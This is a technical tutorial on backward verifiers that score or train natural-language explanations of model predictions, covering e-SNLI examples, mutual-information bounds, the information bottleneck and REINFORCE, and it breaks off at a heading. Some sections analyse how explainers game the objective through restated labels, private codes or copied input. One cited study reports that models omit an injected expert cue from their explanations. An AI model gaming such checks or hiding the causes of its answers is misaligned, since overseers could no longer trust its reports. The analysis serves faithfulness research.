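# Training explanations with a backward verifier: checking that an explanation determines the prediction, and where the check fails

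## What a backward verifier is and what it is meant to check

A backward verifier is an auxiliary neural network that tests an explanation of a model's prediction by trying to recover the prediction from the explanation. Success means that the explanation carries information about the prediction, while failure suggests that it is vague, off topic, or an argument for some other answer. Developers can use the result to score existing explanations or to train the network that writes them to produce more informative ones. Some versions try to recover the model's input or internal state instead.

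The idea of a backward verifier grew out of image captioning and rationale selection. In image captioning, researchers trained captioning models so that a classifier could identify a picture's category from its caption. In rationale selection, one network picks a few words from a text and another must classify the text from those words. The idea also draws on information-maximising generation, which trains a generator so that a second network can recover a hidden variable from the generator's output.

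### A running example

In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (labelled "neutral"). In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) had crowd workers explain the label of each of the roughly 570,000 pairs in the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus. One pair has the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed". The label is contradiction, and the worker wrote "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed".

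Models can take the worker's place. The *predictor* is the model whose output needs explaining. Here it takes the premise and the hypothesis and outputs a label. The *explainer* is the network that produces the explanatory sentence. It may be a separate network or the predictor itself, as when someone asks a chatbot why it gave an answer. In the simplest arrangement, the *verifier* receives the explainer's sentence without the premise or the hypothesis, and outputs a probability for each of the three labels. Given the sentence about the stick and the hands, it should assign contradiction a much higher probability than the other two labels.

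The check assumes that a good explanation determines the label. Human explanations in this dataset nearly always do. A network that Camburu and colleagues trained to predict labels from the workers' explanations alone got 96.83% of the test labels right. They warn that this may not hold for other data. "A woman is a person" correctly explains why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park", but it explains equally well why the same premise contradicts "There is no person in the park". A verifier that reads only the explanation cannot determine which label was meant. The high score reflects how people wrote these explanations and does not show how a model's explanations relate to its own predictions.

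The verifier checks an explanation against the predictor's label, whether or not that label is correct. If the predictor mistakenly labels the stick pair neutral, an explanation that correctly argues for contradiction should fail the check. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that tests of whether explanations reflect a model's reasoning should not rely on correct labels supplied by people, because those labels bring in people's beliefs about what the model ought to do.

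### Why a fluent explanation needs checking

Training an explainer on human explanations can teach it to write well, but does not tie its sentences to the predictor's computation. In the network that Camburu and colleagues built, an encoder turns the two sentences into a vector of features, and a classifier computes the label from that vector. A text decoder receives the same vector, along with the chosen label as a word, and writes the explanation. Camburu (2020) points out in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* that the decoder has no access to the inner workings of the classifier. It is trained only to produce the kind of explanation people write for such a pair and label, which it can do without that access.

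Adding the decoder barely changed accuracy, which was 83.96% with it and 84.01% without. The researchers also read the explanations for the first 100 test pairs, and among the 80 pairs with the right label, only 34.68% of the explanations were correct arguments. The classifier evidently did not need a good argument from the decoder to reach the right label. Current language models argue far better, but the structural gap between explanation and decision remains. When a model explains an answer it has already given, the explanation comes from a further computation conditioned on that answer. Eftekharizadeh (2026) notes in *What Would Falsify It?* that nothing guarantees this computation accesses the representation that produced the decision.

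The verifier is meant to catch explanations that don't determine the predicted label. If the explainer writes "The adult is wearing black", the sentence is true and fluent but has no bearing on the label, so the verifier can do little better than guess. If the explainer writes "An adult can hold a stick while walking away", which supports the label neutral, the verifier outputs neutral, and the mismatch with the predictor's label reveals the problem.

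In training, the mismatch becomes a penalty. A *regulariser*, in the sense that matters here, is a term added to the task loss with a weight:

total loss = task loss + λ × (−log q(ŷ | e))

Here ŷ is the predictor's label, e is the explanation, and q(ŷ | e) is the probability that the verifier assigns to that label after reading e. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.11 when this probability is 0.9 and about 1.10 when it is one third. The same quantity yields a lower bound on mutual information, the amount of information the explanation provides about the prediction. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts in training, and it needs tuning because loss terms can differ greatly in size. Camburu and colleagues combined a label loss with a loss for imitating human explanations, which was much larger because it sums over every word, and they tried nine weightings before choosing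 one. If the developer freezes the predictor, the task loss no longer trains anything and the penalty affects only the explainer.

### Explaining after the prediction, or predicting through the explanation

The system just described is *predict-then-explain*, meaning it produces the label first and then the explanation. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) observes that this design does not guarantee that the explanation reflects how the system arrived at the label.

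*Explain-then-predict* reverses the order. One network writes an explanation from the premise and hypothesis, and a second predicts the label from the explanation alone, so the explanation has to contain whatever determines the label. When Camburu and colleagues used this order, label accuracy fell to between 81.6% and 81.7%, while the share of correct explanations (again among pairs with the right label) rose to 49.8%, and to 64.27% with an attention mechanism. Not all of that gain is due to the order, because they had chosen the earlier model for its label accuracy and chose these for the quality of their text. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* reports that on CoS-E, a newer dataset with more answer classes, the reversed order significantly reduced both label accuracy and explanation quality.

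Like the second network in that design, a backward verifier predicts the label from the explanation, but the system does not use the verifier's prediction as its output. The predictor has already produced the label separately, so the verifier shows only that the label can also be derived from the explanation. This avoids the loss of accuracy, but it no longer ensures that the predictor used the explanation to reach its prediction.

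That assurance is weaker than it looks. The first network in an explain-then-predict system could compute a label internally and then generate a sentence to fit it. The sentence would cause the final label without describing how the first network reached it. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that someone still has to verify, and their caution seems warranted here. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out its steps before answering, gives even less assurance, because the model still has the question in its input and can answer from that. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) describes tests that insert a mistake into the written steps and look for cases where the answer doesn't change.

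Explanations can also be extractive or free-text. An *extractive rationale* is a selection from the input. For the stick pair, it might be "holds a stick" and "empty-handed". *Teach Me to Explain* (2021), a review of explanation datasets, gives two conditions for an extractive rationale: it should be short and coherent, and it should be sufficient for the prediction without the full text. A *free-text explanation* is written in sentences and is not limited to the words of the input. Given only the two extracts, the verifier must infer that someone holding a stick is not empty-handed. A free-text explanation can state that inference, so that the verifier only has to recognise the conclusion. It can also add false statements that are not in the input.

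### Faithfulness, plausibility, fidelity and recoverability

Researchers do not always distinguish between the faithfulness, plausibility and correctness of an explanation. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reports what produced the prediction, and *plausibility* is how convincing people find it. Jacovi and Goldberg's version of this distinction is now standard. In their example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst outcome here. *Correctness* is a separate property, which is how sound the explanation is as an argument. If a model's reasons are bad, a faithful explanation has to give a bad argument.

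Nobody can measure faithfulness directly, because the process it refers to is hidden. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the available measures as proxies that rest on different assumptions and can give different results, and calls faithfulness an open validation problem. One proxy, from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), is whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs.

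Verifier training aims at *fidelity*, the agreement between explanation and prediction, which different papers define differently. In one usage that Jacovi and Goldberg report, the explanation is itself a small model, such as a decision tree, and fidelity is how often it reproduces the original model's decisions. In *Learning to Explain with Complemental Examples*, Kanehira and Harada (2018) explained an image classifier's output with an attribute ("throat color is white") and a set of example images. They trained a verifier, which they call a reasoner, to recover the classifier's output from these and the original image. Part of what they mean by fidelity is how often the two outputs agree. On a task of rating photographs as attractive or not, the classifier and reasoner were almost equally accurate, at 64.7% and 64.6%, but agreed on only 73.8% of the images. A verifier's outputs therefore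 have to be compared with the predictions themselves, because a verifier can match the predictor's accuracy and still often disagree with it.

*Recoverability* is how well a verifier can recover its target from the explanation. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, measured it for language models that explain their chess moves. She masked direct mentions of the move, gave the position and the explanation to a verifier model, and counted how often it named the right move. When GPT-4.1-mini served as both explainer and verifier, it recovered the move the explainer had chosen in 38% to 40% of cases, but the puzzle's correct solution in only 6% to 9%. The explanations evidently contained more information about the model's choice than about the best move. With two other models as verifiers, recovery of the chosen move fell below 10%, so recoverability depends on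 the verifier as well as the explanation. Parfenova treats it as a behavioural proxy for faithfulness, not as direct evidence about the model's internal computation.

### Three claims about an explanation

When a verifier succeeds, it shows that one can recover the prediction from the explanation. It does not show that the explanation gives a good reason for the prediction, which is a stronger claim, or that it reports what caused the prediction, which is stronger still and is what faithfulness requires.

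An explanation can give a good reason for a label and let the verifier recover that label without describing why the predictor chose it. In an invented variant of the running example, the hypothesis is "An adult is walking away with nothing in hand", and the predictor has learned to answer "contradiction" whenever a hypothesis contains the word "nothing", whatever the premise. The explainer writes, "The adult is holding a stick, so the adult's hands are not empty." This is a good reason for the label, and the verifier recovers contradiction from it with near certainty. But the stick played no part in the prediction. If the premise became "An adult puts down a stick and walks away with nothing in hand", the right label would be entailment, and this predictor would still output contradiction. The verifier cannot detect this because it never receives the predictor's behaviour on any other input.

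Such shortcuts are common in real data. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) showed that a classifier can do well on these datasets without seeing the premise; Camburu and colleagues cite 67% accuracy, where guessing would give about a third. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still finds that "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" are the leading signals of contradiction. Explanations are harder to produce by shortcut. When Camburu and colleagues trained an explainer on hypotheses alone, about 7 of its first 100 explanations were correct, while a matching classifier got 66 labels right. Still, this does not rule out the invented case, in which the explainer reads both sentences and writes a proper argument while the predictor uses only one word.

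The true report in that case would be "The hypothesis contains the word 'nothing'". A verifier trained on human reasons might well score it below the false report, since people rarely give reasons like that. Training against such a verifier could then favour the false report.

Either of the two weaker claims can also be true without the other. "A woman is a person" supports a prediction that the verifier cannot recover from it. Conversely, an explainer and a verifier that train together might come to use "The adult is dressed in black" for every contradiction. The verifier could then recover the prediction through a *private code*, a convention that signals the answer without stating a reason for it.

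Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make a parallel argument about systems that describe a language model's internal state in words and check the description by reconstructing the state from it. They imagine a description with two claims: that the state responds to words like "sorry", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. If the first claim is enough to reconstruct the state, deleting the second would not lower the score. A false account of the state's purpose would also score as well as a true one if its wording led to the same reconstruction. This is a thought experiment, but the argument applies directly to predictions.

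Eftekharizadeh also found evidence that explanations leave out known causes. The experiment put a sentence before multiple-choice questions claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Three of the four models tested credited the expert in their explanations on at most 1.8% of items, and the fourth did so on 6.4%. An explanation that argued for the chosen option on its merits could easily pass a backward verifier. Eftekharizadeh notes that the omission does not show whether the cue influenced the writing of the explanation, since a model might use a cue without naming it. Either way, someone who read only the explanation would not learn about the expert.

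## Choosing what the verifier must recover: the mutual-information calculation

We can use information theory to measure the penalty −log q(ŷ | e) in bits, and the same calculation shows which bad explanations receive a low penalty.

Write X for the input, Ŷ for the prediction and E for the explanation, each varying from case to case. The entropy H(Ŷ) is a reader's uncertainty about the prediction before seeing the explanation. With three equally likely labels it is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. The conditional entropy H(Ŷ | E) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Mutual information is the difference:

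I(E;Ŷ) = H(Ŷ) − H(Ŷ | E)

It is zero if the explanation has no bearing on the label, and 1.585 bits if the explanation always settles it.

### Deriving the lower bound

The last term is hard to compute because it requires p(ŷ | e), the true frequency of each label among all the cases where the explainer writes exactly e. Free-text sentences hardly ever recur, so nobody can obtain these frequencies by counting.

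Barber and Agakov (2003), in *The IM Algorithm*, found a way round this for noisy communication channels, where a decoder has to recover a message from a distorted signal. Here the prediction is the message, the explanation is the signal and the verifier is the decoder. The derivation starts from the definition of conditional entropy:

H(Ŷ | E) = −average of log₂ p(ŷ | e)

The average runs over the pairs of prediction and explanation that the system produces. Now bring in the verifier's probability q(ŷ | e) by multiplying and dividing by it inside the logarithm:

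log₂ p(ŷ | e) = log₂ q(ŷ | e) + log₂ [p(ŷ | e) / q(ŷ | e)]

Averaging both sides and substituting into the definition of mutual information gives

I(E;Ŷ) = H(Ŷ) + average of log₂ q(ŷ | e) + average of log₂ [p(ŷ | e) / q(ŷ | e)]

For any fixed explanation, the last average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the verifier's probabilities from the true ones. It is never negative. The logarithm is a concave function, so the average of log₂ (q/p) under p is at most the logarithm of the average of q/p, and that average is at most 1 because the verifier's probabilities sum to 1. Dropping the divergence can therefore only lower the right-hand side:

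I(E;Ŷ) ≥ H(Ŷ) + average of log₂ q(ŷ | e)

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) follows the same steps and adds the condition for equality, that the verifier's probabilities match the true ones almost everywhere.

The second term on the right is the training penalty with its sign reversed. If the developer has frozen the predictor, H(Ŷ) is constant, so lowering the penalty raises the bound. If the predictor is still learning, H(Ŷ) can change, and only the task loss keeps the predictor from drifting towards answering "neutral" to everything. That drift would make the prediction trivial to recover and bring the penalty to zero, but it would also bring H(Ŷ), and therefore the mutual information, to zero.

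### What a score certifies

Suppose the three labels are equally likely and the verifier always assigns probability 0.9 to the right one. Since log₂ 0.9 is −0.152, the bound is 1.585 − 0.152, or about 1.43 bits. The true value of I(E;Ŷ) is the full 1.585 bits, because the verifier can always rank the right label first only if the explanation determines the label. The 0.152-bit gap is the KL divergence, and it arises entirely because the verifier assigns the right label 0.9 instead of 1.

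Suppose instead that the verifier's top label matches the predictor's label in 90% of cases, and that the verifier always puts 0.9 on its top label and 0.05 on each of the others. The average logarithm is then 0.9 × (−0.152) + 0.1 × (−4.322), or −0.569, and the bound drops to 1.02 bits. Overconfidence reduces it further. If the verifier puts 0.98 on its top label and 0.01 on each of the others, with the same match rate, the bound is 0.89 bits. The bound can even be negative, as it was for some of the decoders that Barber and Agakov tried on simulated mobile-phone signals. Mutual information can't be negative, so the developer learns nothing about the explanations from a negative bound.

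A verifier's accuracy alone also limits the remaining uncertainty about the label, through Fano's inequality. With three labels and an error rate of r, that uncertainty is at most h(r) + r bits, where h(r) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability r. Camburu and colleagues trained a network on crowd workers' explanations, and its error rate was 3.17%, which leaves at most 0.23 bits. If the labels are equally likely, those explanations carried at least 1.35 of the possible 1.585 bits about the label.

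A high score is good evidence that the explanation carries the information, because the bound cannot exceed the true mutual information whichever verifier is used. A low score may mean that the explanation lacks the information or that this verifier failed to extract it. The guarantee applies to true averages, however, and a verifier may have memorised the examples it trained on, so the developer has to compute the score on fresh cases.

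The size of the gap depends on how the verifier is trained. In *Adversarial Mutual Information for Text Generation*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2020) used a bound of this kind to train dialogue and translation models. They argue that a backward network fitted to bland generated text moves away from the true posterior and then gives unreliable rewards, which lead the generator back to bland text. The inequality still holds, but a loose bound does not reliably show which of two explanations carries more information.

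### Three quantities a verifier might measure

So far the verifier has recovered the prediction from the explanation. Call this *prediction recovery*; its quantity is I(E;Ŷ).

*Input recovery* asks for more. The verifier receives the label together with the explanation and has to reconstruct the input, which gives I(X;(Ŷ,E)). Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *MPII*, do this for natural language inference, with a backward network that generates the premise and hypothesis inside an adversarial regulariser. The bound has the same form:

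I(X;(Ŷ,E)) ≥ H(X) + average of log₂ q(x | ŷ, e)

A developer can estimate H(Ŷ) by counting labels, but H(X), the entropy of English sentence pairs, is unknown. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (a 2019 review of such bounds) points out that the bound is a usable estimate only when the target's entropy is known. Training can still raise the bound when H(X) is unknown, because H(X) doesn't depend on the explainer, but the developer can't calculate the bound's value in bits.

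Input recovery also splits into two parts:

I(X;(Ŷ,E)) = I(X;Ŷ) + I(X;E | Ŷ)

The first part is the information the label alone gives about the input, which the explanation cannot change. Only the second part depends on the explanation, and most of it has little to do with the label. If we treat the roughly 570,000 pairs in e-SNLI as distinct and equally likely, identifying one takes about 19.1 bits, and the label supplies at most 1.585. The remaining 17.5 bits or so describe details of the scene, such as sticks, dogs, parks and the colours of people's clothes. An explainer can therefore increase this reward far more by describing the scene than by arguing for the label.

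Liu and colleagues write that their training ensures faithfulness and makes the explanation depict how the model works. The mutual-information quantity measures how closely the label and explanation depend on the input, but it contains no term for the computation between input and label. The claim that the explanation depicts how the model works would therefore need separate evidence.

The third option, *added information*, is I(E;Ŷ | X): what the explanation adds about the prediction for someone who already has the input. This sounds closest to what an explanation is for. Yet for any deterministic predictor it is exactly zero. Written out,

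I(E;Ŷ | X) = H(Ŷ | X) − H(Ŷ | X, E)

A deterministic predictor always gives the same label for the same input, so H(Ŷ | X) is zero. Conditioning on the explanation as well cannot raise the entropy, which is never negative, so H(Ŷ | X, E) is also zero. The difference between the two, I(Ŷ; E | X), is therefore zero for every explanation, including a perfectly accurate one.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove a matching result about decisions. They consider an ideal agent who sees a model's input features and prediction, then chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. If an explanation is a function of those features and that prediction, which they call a "garbling" of what the agent already has, it cannot improve the agent's expected payoff. The result also covers summaries of a network's internal activity when the input and prediction determine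 that activity. If the features include everything the model used, the ideal agent gains nothing from the prediction either.

This should not count against explanations, because real readers, unlike the ideal agent, do not know how inputs, predictions and outcomes are jointly distributed across the population. As Guo and colleagues put it, anyone who expects explanations to help people is assuming that people cannot extract all the information in the features.

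The result of zero also assumes that the model is deterministic. A language model that samples its answers may label the same pair "contradiction" on 70% of runs and "neutral" on the rest, which leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty once the input is known. A written explanation can then carry information about which answer the model gave. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) uses the same mutual information, with the chain of thought in place of the explanation, and finds that it must be above zero for a monitor to learn anything from the reasoning. But a chain of thought that only stated the answer would supply all 0.88 bits.

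Conditioning on the explanation instead of the input doesn't help much. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a chain of thought counts as complete if the prompt adds little information about the answer beyond what the reasoning already gives, so that I(X;Ŷ | E) is near zero. For a deterministic predictor, this equals H(Ŷ | E), the uncertainty about the prediction that remains after prediction recovery. An explanation that only restates the label therefore counts as complete. The framework has a separate condition, necessity, for whether the model uses its reasoning.

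### Usable information under a limited verifier

Added information is zero because Shannon's theory puts no limit on the reader's computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages. With unlimited computation, anyone who knows the public key could decrypt the text, so the encrypted and plain versions carry the same mutual information with any topic a reader might want to predict, even though the encrypted version is useless to any actual reader.

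Their remedy is to fix a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear classifiers or all networks of a given design, and to measure uncertainty by the best that any member of the family can do:

H_V(Ŷ | E) = the smallest average of −log₂ f(ŷ | e) over all f in V

I_V(E → Ŷ) = H_V(Ŷ) − H_V(Ŷ | E)

Here H_V(Ŷ) is the smallest loss attainable without seeing the explanation. The result is called *V-information*, or usable information. The definition requires "optional ignorance", meaning that the family must always include a predictor that ignores the extra evidence. This guarantees that V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. Otherwise it can be asymmetric, so E may be useful for predicting Ŷ but not the reverse. Computation can also increase V-information, as when someone decrypts a message, but it never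 increases Shannon information.

The verifier's score can also be read as a measure of V-information. Let V be the family of networks the developer is willing to train, and suppose it can at least reproduce the overall label frequencies. The best lower bound these networks can reach is H(Ŷ) minus their smallest average loss, which equals I_V(E → Ŷ). The 1.43 bits are therefore a cautious estimate of the total information in the explanation and, if training has found the best network, a direct measurement of the information that verifiers of this kind can use. Xu and colleagues also show that the error in estimating V-information from samples typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so four times as many examples halve it. Richer families need more data because they overfit more easily.

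To measure added information in this way, the developer needs two verifiers. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, worked out the method for a different purpose, finding which grammatical properties each layer of a language model makes accessible beyond what the words themselves reveal. They trained one classifier on a baseline and another on the baseline plus the layer's representation, and took the difference in performance. With the input as the baseline and the explanation as the addition, this becomes

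I_V(E → Ŷ | X) = H_V(Ŷ | X) − H_V(Ŷ | X, E)

Suppose the best verifier that reads only the premise and hypothesis always assigns probability 0.5 to the predictor's label, a loss of 1 bit. When it also reads the explanation, the best verifier assigns 0.9, a loss of 0.152 bits. The explanation therefore adds 0.85 usable bits, even though it adds no Shannon information, because it supplies a piece of reasoning that the verifier could not do itself.

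However, the score now depends on the verifier being unable to imitate the predictor from the input alone. If it could, its loss would be near zero before it read any explanation, and no explanation could lower it much further. Poor training can also overstate the information in the two-verifier comparison, whereas in prediction recovery it can only understate it. If the input-only verifier is poorly trained, its loss is inflated, which makes the explanation seem more informative than it is. A developer who trains the two verifiers for unequal lengths of time could easily report a false improvement.

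Using a limited verifier also doesn't remove the incentive to restate the label. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) computed this two-verifier score on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. Both verifiers were T5-base, a fairly small language model. A sentence that just gave the answer scored 0.673, close to the maximum of about 0.69 for yes-or-no answers in natural-log units. A rewording of the question with its answer filled in scored 0.505, and the relevant facts that human annotators had listed scored 0.121. *RORA* and the earlier *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) both introduce scores intended to discount such leaks.

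Limiting the verifier excludes some private codes. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can have high total information but low usable information if it encodes a label in a highly nonlinear way. An explainer that hid the label in an intricate function of letter counts would gain nothing if the verifier couldn't compute that function. But almost any verifier can learn a simple code, such as one stock sentence for each of the three labels.

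### Nine inputs and three useless explainers

We can compare the incentives in a small example with nine equally likely inputs, three for each of three labels. Within each label, one input shows an adult in black, one in red and one in blue, so clothing color is independent of the label. The predictor is deterministic. Identifying the input takes log₂ 9 ≈ 3.170 bits, and identifying the label takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits.

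Three explainers work on this data. One restates the label, one copies out the input, and one names the colour of the clothes.

| Explainer | Prediction recovery, I(E;Ŷ) | Input recovery, I(X;(Ŷ,E)) | Added information, I(E;Ŷ \| X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the label | 1.585 | 1.585 | 0 |
| Copies the input | 1.585 | 3.17 | 0 |
| Names the colour | 0 | 3.17 | 0 |
| *Maximum possible* | *1.585* | *3.17* | *0* |

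Restating the label reaches the maximum for prediction recovery because it leaves no uncertainty about the label. Under input recovery it scores 1.585 bits, the same as an empty explanation, because the verifier receives the label anyway. Naming the colour scores zero for prediction recovery because the colour gives no information about the label, but it reaches the maximum for input recovery because the label and colour together identify one of the nine inputs. Copying the input reaches both maxima, so adding the two rewards would not eliminate copying.

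These results do not depend on the small numbers. Prediction recovery cannot exceed H(Ŷ), because the remaining uncertainty cannot be negative. Any explanation that assigns a different sentence to each label reaches H(Ŷ), whatever the sentences mean. By the same argument, input recovery cannot exceed H(X). If the inputs within each label are numbered, an explanation that gives only the input's number reaches this maximum, because the label and the number together identify the input. If each label has the same number of equally likely inputs, the explanation is also statistically independent of the label, so it reaches the maximum while containing no information about the prediction. For a deterministic predictor, the maximum added information is zero, and every explanation reaches it. In the usable version, the maximum is H_V(Ŷ | X), the limited verifier's uncertainty about the prediction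 after reading the input. An explanation that restates the label removes all of this uncertainty, as long as the verifier can read the label.

A better verifier would not fix any of this. The figures in the table are the true mutual information, with the KL gap already closed, and the useless explanations have the highest values. Improving the verifier only brings the measured values closer to these figures.

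An honest explainer gains no advantage under either recovery target. Suppose this predictor relies on trigger words, and the honest explainer names the word that triggered the prediction. Each label has three inputs and two trigger words of its own, one appearing in two of the inputs and the other in the third. Prediction recovery gives the honest explanation 1.585 bits, the same as restating the label. Input recovery gives it 1.585 bits for the label and 0.918 for the choice of trigger word, 2.50 in total, which is less than copying the input or naming the colour would score.

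Training won't necessarily find an objective's optimum. An explainer that starts by imitating human explanations, and is still penalized for departing from them, may never begin stating labels. But a developer can use the calculation to see which failures each objective encourages, and so what to look for. Prediction recovery encourages restated labels and private codes. Input recovery encourages copied text and irrelevant detail. The usable version of added information also encourages restated labels, along with scores that come more from a weak input-only verifier than from the explanation.

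### The information bottleneck

Copying the input is such an obvious way to cheat that one naturally wants to charge for length. The *information bottleneck* does this in terms of information, by subtracting a penalty for everything the explanation reveals about the input:

score = I(E;Ŷ) − β × I(X;E)

The weight β sets the price of a bit. With β at 0.5, the explainers from the nine-input example score as follows.

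| Explainer | I(E;Ŷ) | I(X;E) | Score at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the label | 1.585 | 1.585 | 0.79 |
| Names the trigger word | 1.585 | 2.50 | 0.33 |
| Copies the input | 1.585 | 3.17 | 0 |
| Names the colour | 0 | 1.585 | −0.79 |

The penalty addresses copying and irrelevant detail, but it also ranks the honest explanation below the restated label, because it penalizes the information the honest explanation contains besides the label.

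*Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) proves that no setting of β avoids this when the label is a function of the input. An explanation computed from the input cannot carry more information about the label than about the input, so I(E;Ŷ) ≤ I(X;E). The score is therefore at most (1 − β) × I(E;Ŷ), which for β between 0 and 1 is at most (1 − β) × H(Ŷ). An exact copy of the label reaches this bound for every such β. When β is above 1, the best policy is to write the same explanation for every input. *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck* (2026) finds the same two solutions, the labelling itself or a constant.

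Replacing the penalty on bits with a fixed limit does not help either. Kolchinsky and colleagues describe, in effect, an explainer that gives the label with some probability and otherwise writes a fixed filler. Adjusting that probability lets it meet any limit up to H(Ŷ), and no other explainer under the same limit conveys more about the label. They note that more interesting solutions may be equally good, but the bottleneck objective does not favor them over this one. Their results also hold approximately when the label is almost a function of the input.

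They tested this on images of handwritten digits, using a network that squeezed each image through a layer of two units. Varying β produced only three kinds of solution: no compression, one tight cluster for each digit, and a single cluster for everything. Squaring the penalty produced solutions in between, but the groupings had no apparent meaning. One run kept the 1s and the 7s apart and lumped the other eight digits together, and other runs with the same setting grouped the digits differently.

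The bottleneck works better when the form of the explanation prevents the explainer from writing the label. In *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020) let the explainer only select sentences from the input, and a second network predicts the label from those sentences. Their penalty compares the probability of selecting each sentence with a target rate chosen in advance. They point out that this alone does not prevent copying, since an explainer that selected every sentence regardless of content would pass on the whole input, so they keep the target rate below one half. On FEVER, a fact-checking task, the system scored 84.7 on label prediction (weighted F1, where 100 is perfect), against 89.5 for a model that read the full text. Its selections agreed with human ones somewhat better than those of systems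 that penalise length directly, though this agreement measures only plausibility.

Recent systems set the limit in other ways. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (Singh, Barsky and colleagues, 2026) trains a module to mark the important parts of an image, using a frozen classifier's accuracy on the masked image as the signal. Its quality measure subtracts the share of pixels marked as important, so if two masks both preserve the right answer, the one that marks far more of the image than necessary scores lower. The standard tests in the paper's comparison barely reflected this difference.

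Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, let the user set the budget. Their forecaster first accounts for the usual seasonal pattern and the recent level and scale, then selects a small part of what is left. It forecasts with low error using only 14–20% of the observations. With the seasonal pattern, level and scale held fixed, the forecast depends only on the selection, which is a stronger link between explanation and prediction than a backward verifier provides. This guarantee covers the step from selection to forecast, but the network that makes the selection still reads the whole history, and its choice of which values to keep can convey information that the values alone would not.

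## Turning the verifier into a training signal

To improve explanations, and not only score existing ones, a developer has to feed the verifier's output back into the explainer. One round of training on the stick pair works as follows.

1. The predictor reads the premise and hypothesis and outputs a label, here contradiction.
2. The explainer reads the pair and the label, and samples a sentence word by word from its own probabilities.
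3. The verifier reads the sentence and assigns a probability to each label. The reward is the logarithm of the probability of contradiction, which is the earlier penalty with its sign reversed.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the explainer's weights to make high-reward sentences more likely.
5. The developer either keeps the verifier frozen or trains it further on the new sentences, and the next round begins.

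### Why sampled text blocks the gradient

Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss. This requires every step from the weights to the loss to be smooth, but sampling a word is not smooth. Suppose the explainer gives "stick" a probability of 0.6 and "coat" 0.4. The verifier receives only the word the explainer samples, not the probabilities. If a small change in the weights moves 0.6 to 0.601, the same random number almost always produces the same word, so the verifier's score doesn't change. Very occasionally the word changes and the score jumps. The derivative is therefore either zero or undefined, so backpropagation through the sampled word gives no information about how to adjust the explainer's weights.

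However, the average reward over all possible explanations is a smooth function of the weights. A developer can calculate this average exactly when there are only a few possible explanations. Kanehira and Harada did so for the attributes in their image explanations, which come from a short fixed list. This isn't feasible for sentences, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ sequences of 15 words.

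### Weighting each sample by its reward

REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, estimates the gradient of the average reward from samples. The average reward is the sum of p(e) × R(e) over all explanations, where p(e) is the probability that the explainer writes e and R(e) is the reward. Only p(e) depends on the explainer's weights, and the gradient of p(e) equals p(e) times the gradient of log p(e). Substituting this gives

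gradient of the average reward = average of R(e) × gradient of log p(e)

The right-hand side is an average over sampled explanations, so the developer can estimate it by sampling a few. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) note in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* that this doesn't require backpropagating through the sample or the function that scores it. The verifier can therefore be any model that returns a score, even one the developer can only access over the internet.

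The drawback is that the estimate is noisy. Suppose the explainer has two candidate sentences for the stick pair and writes each half the time. "Holding a stick means the hands are not empty" leads the verifier to give contradiction a probability of 0.9, for a reward of −0.105. "The adult is wearing black" leaves the probability at one third, for a reward of −1.099. Suppose also that a single weight controls the choice, and that the gradient of log p(e) is +0.5 for the good sentence and −0.5 for the bad one. Sampling the good sentence gives an estimate of −0.053, which makes that sentence slightly *less* likely. Sampling the bad sentence gives +0.549. The average of the two, +0.248, is correct, but training on single samples would move the weight back and forth.

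The usual remedy is to subtract a *baseline*, typically the average reward. This doesn't change the average gradient as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the sampled sentence, because the probabilities sum to 1, so the subtracted part averages to zero. With a baseline of −0.602, both rounds in the example produce exactly +0.248, but with many possible sentences a baseline only reduces the noise. Jang and colleagues point out that the variance of this estimator grows in proportion to the number of dimensions in the sample, which makes it slow to converge. A single reward for a whole sentence also doesn't show which words contributed to it.

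### Making the sample smooth

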